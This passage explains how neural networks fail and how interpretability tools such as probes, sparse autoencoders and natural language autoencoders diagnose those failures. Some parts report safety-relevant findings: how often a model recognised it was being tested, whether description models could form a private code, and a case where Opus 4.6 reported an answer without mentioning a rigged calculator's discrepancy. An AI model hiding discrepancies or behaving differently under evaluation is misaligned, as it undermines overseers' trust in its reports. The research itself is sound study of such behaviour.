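A function's risk is its average loss over the whole population of cases it might meet, including those not in the training data. Even the ideal function usually has some risk, because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to tell a wolf from a dog. When the loss counts wrong answers, this minimum is the Bayes error. The excess risk is the difference between a trained network's risk and the ideal function's, and it is the sum of three parts:

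```
R(trained) - R(ideal)
   = R(best in family) - R(ideal)           approximation error
   + R(best fit)       - R(best in family)  estimation error
   + R(trained)        - R(best fit)        optimisation error
```

R is the risk. The family is the set of functions that the chosen architecture can compute with some choice of weights. The best fit is the member of that family with the lowest training loss, and the trained network is the member that training produced.

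The XOR task illustrates each part. Suppose all four inputs are equally common and an output counts as "1" if it is above some cut-off. A network without a hidden layer can get at most three of the four inputs right, so its approximation error is at least 25%. Adding a hidden layer removes this error. But if the training data lack the input 1, 1, a network that computes "or" fits them perfectly and is still wrong on a quarter of the cases. More data would reduce this estimation error. Even with the right architecture and all four examples, the developer may stop training too soon. After the first of Piamsa-nga's adjustments, the network returned 0.548 for the input 0, 1 and 0.552 for 1, 1. No cut-off classifies both correctly, because the input that should give 0 has the higher output. The remedy for this optimisation error is more or better training.

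The parts aren't independent. A larger network may reduce approximation error but increase estimation error if the data stay the same. Optimisation error can be negative, because the weights with the lowest loss on the training data are not always the best for new cases. Developers exploit this when they stop training early.

Nobody knows the ideal risk for photographs of wolves, so the formula is more useful for thinking about a shortfall than for measuring it. Karpathy (2019), in *A recipe for training neural networks*, suggests human performance as a rough guide. Developers can classify the test cases themselves, or have people label the test set twice and check how well one set of labels predicts the other.

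### Mistakes that raise no alarm

Many shortfalls come from ordinary mistakes in the training pipeline. A mistake in conventional code often stops the program, as when the marks program crashed on a single mark. But Karpathy says training "fails silently", meaning that a misconfigured network usually still trains but works a bit worse.

Suppose a network is trained to tell whether the arrow on a road sign points left or right. Developers often add mirror images of their photographs to get more training data. Mirroring reverses the arrow, so the label must be reversed too, but a programmer may forget to do this. According to *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, such a network can still work quite well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answers for them. Here it could recognise them by the backwards lettering on the sign, but it would be using some of its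 capacity to compensate for the bug.

In another of Karpathy's examples, programmers cap the loss when they meant to cap the size of the gradients, which is often done so that one strange example can't change the weights too much. If the loss is capped at 5, for example, a slight change in the weights makes no difference to the capped loss of any example whose loss is well above 5. The gradient for that example is zero, so the network learns nothing from the cases it gets most wrong. A bug can also inflate a network's scores. If an index is off by one, a network that should predict the next item in a sequence may receive that item as part of its input. Its scores then look excellent until it has to make predictions without being given that item.

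A score of 93% doesn't show that a model has a fault unless somebody knows that 95% was possible. Karpathy's solution is to test the network's outputs in situations where the right result is known in advance, which doesn't require anyone to understand its activations. An untrained network choosing between 10 categories should give each a probability of about 1/10, so its loss should start at −log(1/10), or about 2.3. A network with enough capacity should be able to memorise two examples and bring its loss close to zero. A network whose inputs have all been replaced with zeros should do worse than one that receives the real data. If any of these predictions fails, there is probably a bug.

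Karpathy also recommends looking at the data after all the processing, immediately before they enter the network. This would expose the road-sign bug, because the developer would see a mirrored arrow next to the wrong label. Another check does use the network's internal workings. Training code handles examples in batches, and a programming mistake can mix information from different examples. To detect this, a developer defines the loss as the output for one example, computes its gradient with respect to every input in the batch, and confirms that the gradient is zero for all the other examples. Finding pipeline faults like these rarely requires interpretability in the stronger sense of explaining what a network has learned.

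### Right answers for the wrong reason

The ranger's network might have correct training code and still be useless in summer. Suppose the test set contains photographs of 500 wolves, 475 of them on snow, and 500 dogs, 25 of them on snow. A network that ignores the animal and outputs "wolf" whenever it detects snow classifies 950 photographs correctly. The developer also has a sound network, which uses only the animal and classifies 940 correctly.

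| Photographs | Snow detector | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 95% | 94% |
| The 50 where the background misleads | 0% | 94% |
| 1,000 new ones, with snow equally common for both animals | 50% | 94% |

The last two rows assume that the sound network makes mistakes equally often on any background. A developer who relies on the original test score will choose the snow detector. Detecting snow is called a shortcut because it gives right answers on the test data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere.

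If snow and the animal's appearance are the only two yes-or-no clues, and they err independently, no rule based on them beats the snow detector on winter photographs. Its excess risk there, relative to those rules, is zero. Using both clues doesn't help because the best guess follows the snow even when they disagree. In a photograph with snow and an animal that looks like a dog, the relative weight is 0.95 × 0.06, or 0.057, for "wolf" and 0.05 × 0.94, or 0.047, for "dog", so a wolf is still slightly more likely, at about 55%. Training has found the best answer to the question in the data, but the ranger had a different question.

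Buda and colleagues describe an experiment in which a classifier of wolves and dogs learned to rely on a snowy background because researchers had deliberately trained it on photographs that would teach it this shortcut. Output tests can expose the shortcut, but only if somebody suspects snow and sorts the photographs by background. The researchers used LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an input mattered to a prediction, to see whether its explanations would help people notice the flaw. Later experiments have tested how often such tools help people find shortcuts.

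A shortcut may affect so few cases that it barely changes the overall score. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), Idahl, Lyu and colleagues removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a set of film-review sentences, so that the word became a sign of praise. The resulting model's accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" was 47.5%, no better than guessing. Such sentences made up under 3.3% of the total, so the shortcut could have lowered overall accuracy by at most about 1.7 percentage points.

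Sometimes an output test shows that a shortcut is available but not whether a model uses it. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Researchers hid one of the sentences and found that models often still gave the right answer on popular datasets. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily rely on the clues that made this possible.

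Lee and colleagues think that looking inside a model could settle such questions, but not with today's methods. They compared four families of methods and found none that was falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the hypothetical example of a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for doctors in those data is also active for men, so inspecting it on the same data can't show whether the model chooses a masculine word because of the person's profession. That requires a sentence in which only one of the two attributes is present, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor. Testing the model's outputs would require the same kind of sentence.

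### A taxi model that loses its place

It isn't always clear which inputs would reveal a fault. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned only from shortest routes. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible and nearly every turn it predicted was legal, so it appeared to have learned the street map.

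Legal moves are weak evidence that a model keeps track of the board or map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore devised harder tests, one of which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. A network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1. In another test, they gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, and the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%.

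A network trained on random walks through the city did much better. It scored 0.50 for continuations, and 74% of its rides remained valid even when each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a network with a good map could produce this through occasional errors, they added errors at the same rate to correct routes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that this network's map was incoherent too.

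Their evidence came from output tests, and their conclusion was wrong for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside that network and found a faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. The network also used this information. When they changed the activations to encode a different intersection, the next move became correct for the new position in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test.

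The network failed because it sometimes misrepresented the taxi's position. It had to represent about 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers per layer, so their directions in activation space overlapped. The signal for the taxi's true position was normally strong enough that the overlap caused no errors. It weakened when the taxi had made many moves and was still far from its destination, a situation that made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. A different intersection could then become the most active, and the network could choose a turn that was legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Many of these position errors still led to legal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tended to have similar representations. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after each move, the share of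 rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so the repair was incomplete.

The original diagnosis is better supported for the network trained on shortest routes, where the same methods could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections and 23.5% of streets.

Output tests therefore found the failures of both networks without anyone examining their internals, but they could not distinguish a poor map from a good map that the network used incorrectly. An engineer needs to know which it is to choose a repair. The random-walk network might need more training on long rides whose destination is still distant, while the other network probably needs training on different kinds of routes.

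### The same picture from different internals

No output test can distinguish two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied such a pair in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every position draws a picture that completely records the network's behaviour. The activations of each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the other in the conventional way to draw the same skull.

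The two networks were very different inside. The conventionally trained one had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms in different contexts. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for instance, the units that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The Picbreeder network came close to having one mechanism per concept, with little interference between concepts.

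They compare the fractured kind to spaghetti code, full of special cases and copied passages. The marks program could be written this way, with a separate copy of the averaging function for each school subject. If all the copies were correct, no student would get a wrong result. But if the school decided to count the final exam double, a programmer would have to find and change every copy, and might miss one.

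For the finished skull, the fractured network's internal structure doesn't matter because the outputs are identical. No input produces a wrong pixel or ever will, so the network has no fault if a fault is something that causes a failure or would cause one under other conditions. But the network could still be worse to build on. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, the Picbreeder network was far better at producing meaningful variations of its picture. They also expect fractured networks to learn less efficiently. If a model uses one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another in physics, improving the first won't improve the second.

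Nobody can check that two large models give identical outputs on every input. They may agree on all the available test data but differ on unusual inputs. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do most harm where training examples are scarce, because a model may fail to apply a general principle there. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly notes that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but respond differently to an intervention.

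This is still a conjecture about large models. The direct evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture, which Kumar and colleagues call a toy domain. They don't claim that the usual training method always leads to fracture, and suspect that the real cause may be optimising for a single fixed goal. There is also evidence against the conjecture. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) used data generated by several independent processes, where a network could track each process separately or track every combination of their states. In one case the separate representation needed 10 dimensions and the combined one needed 242. The transformers learned the separate representation.

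*Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026) proposes to remedy fracture by adding a term to the loss that encourages activation patterns as regular as those in Picbreeder's networks. If such a remedy made later training faster or improved results on unfamiliar inputs, output tests would show the improvement, even though they could not have found the original difference.

### Defects in leading models

Karpathy recommends looking at an image network's first-layer weights, which should pick out edges and not resemble noise. An early example is AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012. Its first layer slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter covered 11 by 11 pixels and moved 4 pixels at a time. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers had learned. They found that many first-layer filters responded to very fine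 or very coarse patterns, with few in between, and that the large steps had caused artefacts in the second layer.

They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the steps to 2 pixels. The standard error rate, which is the share of photographs whose right label was not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. Because they changed both settings, the improvement doesn't show how much each one contributed.

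AlexNet did what its designers intended, better than any other entry, and no specification gave the right filter size. It was defective only compared with a better network that could have been built. Output tests could have led to the same improvement if someone had trained versions with different filters and compared their scores. But there were many settings to try and training was slow, so it helped to have a picture that suggested which ones to change.

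A more recent defect affected vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that some tokens had abnormally large values, mostly in plain areas of background. The networks were using these uninformative patches as working space for other computations, which spoiled maps of where in the image the network was attending. When Darcet and colleagues added a few blank tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and trained the networks again, the abnormal values disappeared from the image patches.

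How much this improved a network depended on the test. For DINOv2, a leading model at the time, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, while the score on one benchmark for locating objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4. A developer who measured only classification would have had little reason to suspect a defect. Someone who tested object location could have noticed that DINOv2 did worse than an older model, but would not have learned from the score that the problem involved a handful of background patches.

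Later work has questioned both the remedy and the explanation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the abnormal tokens and edits their activations while the network runs, which avoids retraining. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) follows the artefacts through one network stage by stage and finds that they appear early, fade briefly and then get worse. At one point an abnormal value grows while the map improves, which suggests large values may not be the only cause.

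## Reading a network's internal state as it runs

Beckmann and colleagues had to look at one taxi network's activations to learn that it had a good street map but used it badly. Tools that read a network without changing it work like print statements in a program. They range from simple statistics to paragraphs of English about a single activation. The tools with the most readable output also add the most interpretation, which leaves more room for error.

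### Statistics from the training run

Developers usually plot the loss throughout training. Many also plot the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, and count the dead units, whose activation is zero for every input. These measurements add almost no computation because the training program already computes losses, gradients and activations. The closest equivalent in software is the dashboard an operations team uses to monitor a server's memory use and response times.

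A dead unit outputs 0 for every input. In the XOR network, the first hidden unit adds the two digits. Suppose an oversized adjustment during training leaves that unit with a constant of −3. Its sums for the four inputs are then −3, −2, −2 and −1, and the network turns all of them into 0. The gradients for the unit's weights are also zero on every input, so further training can't revive it. The loss curve would show that training had stalled but not why, and a count of dead units would suggest the cause.

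Only a few of these statistics have known correct values, such as the starting loss of about 2.3 for a network choosing between 10 categories. A gradient norm near zero may mean that training has finished or is stuck, and a sudden jump may come from bad data or too large a step size. A unit can also look dead because the sample lacked the rare input it responds to. These statistics also reveal very little about what a network has learned, since even the ranger's snow detector would have had an excellent loss curve.

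### Turning middle layers into words

The logit lens shows which token (a word or piece of a word) a language model would predict next if it stopped at an earlier layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, using OpenAI's GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 carries a list of 1,600 numbers for each token through 48 layers, and each layer adds to those numbers. At the end, a matrix converts the list into a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same conversion to the list after an earlier layer, such as layer 12. This is similar to telling a debugger to display some bytes as if they had the type of the function's return value.

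The results often make sense. For a text that began "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early candidate for the next token was "oreceptor", and later layers converged on the correct "oregressive". The lens also takes little compute, since it needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

The lens can miss information that the network holds, however. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that mentioned plasma and then repeated a phrase, so that "plasma" had to come next. GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but it reached the top of the lens's list only in the very last layers. Until then, GPT-2 must have kept some record of "plasma" in a form that the lens could not show. Nostalgebraist also explains how the lens could fail completely. A network could rotate its list of numbers at every layer and undo the rotation at the end. It would make exactly the same predictions, but applying the final conversion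 at the middle layers would produce nonsense.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributed part of the problem to features whose representation changes from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate conversion for each layer. Anthropic has since developed the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the pattern of activations that makes a model more likely to produce that word at some later point, possibly well after the next token. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims of this research on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. All three lenses give their results only as vocabulary items, so they can't show anything that has no word for it.

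### Testing for one property

A linear probe tests an activation for a property that a researcher chose in advance. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a network with three neurons whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] over many texts about cats. The probe measures how closely a new activation matches the direction of this average. For [0.4, 0, 0.2], the cosine similarity is 0.999, so the text is probably about cats. For [0.1, 0.9, 0], it is 0.10. In practice, researchers usually train the probe on labelled examples with and without the property. The probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and reports the property if the total passes a cut-off.

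A probe is the counterpart of a debugger's watch expression, a condition such as `count < 1` that the debugger evaluates as the program runs. Once trained, a probe computes only one weighted sum per activation, so it can run all the time. Anthropic used one to estimate how often its model Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was in a test, and got 8% to 17%.

A probe's accuracy depends on the examples used to train it. If they all concern pet cats, the probe may miss the cats in a veterinary textbook, which the network might represent in a different direction. A defender of Gao's goal warned that training the network against the probe's signal may just move the information elsewhere.

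More importantly for debugging, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, warns that probe results may not reflect how the model performs its own task. The ranger's sound network bases its answer only on the animal, but its activations may still contain traces of the background. A developer might train a probe that accurately detects snow from those activations, then reject the network for a fault it doesn't have.

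### Splitting activations into features

Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, to get a list of candidates without choosing them first. An SAE takes a list of activations *a*, computes a much longer list of feature values *f* in which nearly all entries are zero, and uses *f* to build an approximate copy *a′*:

```
f    = ReLU(E a + c)
a'   = D f + d
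loss = ||a - a'||² + λ (|f1| + |f2| + ... + |fn|)
```

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants c and d. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the feature values, and λ sets how much it counts.

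Suppose a network's activations are just two numbers, currently (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can copy the activations exactly with values of 3 and 4 for the first two features, or with a value of 5 for the third alone. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so the loss is lower with the single feature. It is lower still, at 0.4975, if the SAE uses 4.95 instead of 5, so the penalty that encourages few features also makes the copy slightly inaccurate.

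*Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap lyrics about interpretability from Stanford, describes both this trade-off and the problem that the solution isn't unique. If the dictionary held two copies of the direction (0.6, 0.8), values of 2 and 3 would incur the same L1 penalty as a single 5, so we couldn't use the loss to tell whether the network has one feature or two. Newer designs replace the L1 penalty with other limits on the number of active features, such as keeping only the largest few, but they still don't guarantee that the dictionary matches the network's own variables. *Methodological disaster zone* adds that tightening the limit makes features look more interpretable while making the SAE less trustworthy.

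The nearest software counterpart to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a reverse engineer's tool that divides an unlabelled block of memory into likely variables. SAEs are far more expensive than probes. *Methodological disaster zone* estimates that training the SAEs in GemmaScope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing alone.

A simple linear probe on the original activations beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent, which led Google DeepMind to deprioritise SAEs in 2025. The probe's advantage was clearest on kinds of message that were missing from the training data. In rewriting the activations, the SAEs had lost or scattered information that the much simpler probe could use. SAEs also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a Stanford benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, although a later paper argues that SAEs can beat those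 baselines at steering.

These tests favour probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew which property they wanted to find. An engineer who doesn't yet have a hypothesis can't train a probe, but may still find a flawed list of candidates useful.

### Names that come afterwards

An SAE's features come without labels. Researchers, or a language model they use for the task, label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what those texts have in common. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature from a small early model that seemed to represent God. Such a feature might turn out to respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a label that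 performs well on one set of data may fail on another.

This will disorient people used to ordinary debuggers. In the marks program, the variable `count` has a name because a programmer gave it one. In a language such as C, the programmer would also have declared its type, such as a whole number. The name helped to find the bug because a variable called `count` should not hold 2 when there are three marks.

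A feature's label can't be used this way, because it is a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. If a feature labelled "God" is active on a sentence about a thunderstorm, the network may have confused the two, or the label may be too narrow, and the reading would be the same in either case. A feature also has no declared type, so nothing indicates whether 4.95 is a high value, or whether zero means "no" or "not applicable". Before treating a surprising reading as a sign of a bug, an engineer has to test the label on fresh inputs, including ones where the feature should be inactive.

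### Running the instruments where there is nothing to find

A plausible reading is weak evidence if the tool would have produced it anyway. Researchers have tested for this by applying their tools to networks or labels that contain nothing of interest.

The best-known case is the saliency map. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the maps again. The classifiers' outputs became worthless, but some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, because they had mostly been tracing edges in the photograph. Simpler maps based directly on gradients did change, so the result counts against particular methods. An edge-tracing map would have been worse for the ranger than no map, since it would have outlined the wolf while the network was relying on the snow.

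John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised control tasks for probes in 2019. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always belong to class 7, and trained a probe to recover the labels from a language model's activations. The model can't have learned these labels, so if a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on the arbitrary labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with hidden layers were especially prone to memorising, which is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes.

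SAEs have a similar problem. When researchers trained them on transformers with random weights, several standard scores were close to those for trained transformers. Language has its own structure, and a random network may preserve enough of it for an SAE to find. Some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but good average scores can't show which ones.

### Reading single neurons

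SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as an example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. Many researchers concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily to save space, an idea known as superposition.

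In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, withdrew that reading in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A cat's face and the front of a car both contain a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay two weeks later to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

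Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures have an explanation of this kind. As a neuron learns, it branches into related meanings, and the later branches can look unrelated to the first. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mainly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words too.

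The essay also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, roughly 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in 2023, and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against reading these results as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures come from different models and the standard for counting a neuron as understood has changed.

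Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to that standard. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of a neuron, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another, such as one for socks.

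If Cammarata is right, engineers could use the network's own units and skip the SAE, which takes compute to train and depends on an arbitrary choice of dictionary. But "one main job with offshoots" may be too imprecise a description for debugging, because failures tend to occur on unusual inputs, where a neuron's offshoots matter. The InceptionV1 neuron's response to a car would baffle someone who had labelled it "cats" but not someone who had labelled it "V shapes". The essay makes better labels seem more attainable, but they would still need testing.

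### Descriptions in English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of using a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds NLAs from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with an activation in place of one token and writes a description of that activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. It contains the model's layers only up to the one the activation came from.

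Training minimises the difference between the original activation *a* and the reconstruction:

```
z    = V(a)
loss = average of ||a - R(z)||²
FVE  = 1 - loss / average of ||a - mean(a)||²
```

V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and z the description. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. If returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20–40% of the variance in the activations was lost in translating them into English and back, and the cause of a failure could be in the part that was lost.

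Unmodified copies of a model produce nonsense at this task, because they have never received a middle layer's activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on activations paired with short summaries of the preceding text, written by Claude Opus 4.5. This step alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The reconstructor was then trained on the verbaliser's descriptions, and the verbaliser received a higher reward the closer the reconstruction came to the original.

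The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Another worry is that the verbaliser might help the reconstructor just by repeating the text the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions included the word at 14–27% of positions, which copying can't explain.

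An NLA's description is much easier to use than a list of features. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. NLAs also helped Anthropic find out why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Ordinary debugging had no real counterpart to these descriptions until recently, when programmers became able to ask a language model to summarise a memory dump.

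NLAs take a lot of computation, though. The reinforcement stage for Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Wrong details on the right subject

The description that mentioned the rabbit also referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four of Anthropic's released NLAs into single claims and compared them with the text the model had been reading. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the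 NLA.

The invented details usually stay close to the subject of the text. In one example from Lek and colleagues, the text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the description still shows that the passage is about someone's real name. Given only the descriptions, a language model could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

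Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern. An NLA produced the false claim that a text about Korean historical records cited a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across the last ten tokens were more often correct than claims that appeared once. They therefore read descriptions for themes and give more weight to specific claims that recur.

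Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this to a case in which Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. They concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not been planning to deceive anyone. An attribution method supported the rest of their account, that the model had worked out 491 in advance.

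Checking whether a claim recurs across neighbouring activations is useful, but recurrence isn't independent confirmation. These activations contain much of the same information, and the same verbaliser describes all of them, so it can repeat a mistake.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description's details are correct either. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used one NLA's reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. When the alternative described a different activation, this test picked the right description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the test picked the right one in only 60.2% of 35 cases, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance with so few cases. Denamganaï attributes this to training, which never requires a description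 to rule anything out. "Somebody's real name" is enough to separate the Jonn Hart passage from a recipe, so there is little pressure to get the name right.

More training may not make the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made descriptions more accurate by adding a reward for claims that a language model could verify from the text. They had to restrict this reward to a short final phase, because rewarding accuracy throughout training made the descriptions vague.

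These checks all test claims about the text, which anybody can read. Claims about what the model is doing with the text are harder to test and more interesting to an engineer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions suggested Claude thought it was being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't compare this with what the model really "believed", so they changed the conditions. Rewriting tests to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards representations of being tested raised it. This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something real, but the percentages mean little, since on a test involving blackmail the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

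### Predicting the effect of a change

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether readings of a model's internals help predict what happens when someone changes the suspected cause of a behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function, `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. The model had relied on the parameter names instead of following the arithmetic, and it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after they renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`.

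Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and gave each transcript to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had to estimate whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. In some trials Opus could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions compared with reading the transcript alone. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models with planted faults.

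The NLA's readings nearly always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour. The readings did affect Opus's answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Karvonen and colleagues had left out tools that alter activations, because a predictor with those tools could have tried something close to the experiment itself.

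## Finding which internal component caused an output

A feature can be active without affecting the output, as the snow feature may be in the ranger's sound network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, also notes that feature analysis describes each set of activations in isolation, while many behaviours come from components interacting across layers. To find which component caused an output, an engineer has to change something inside the network and run it again, much as Zeller did with the sorting program.

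### Replacing one activation

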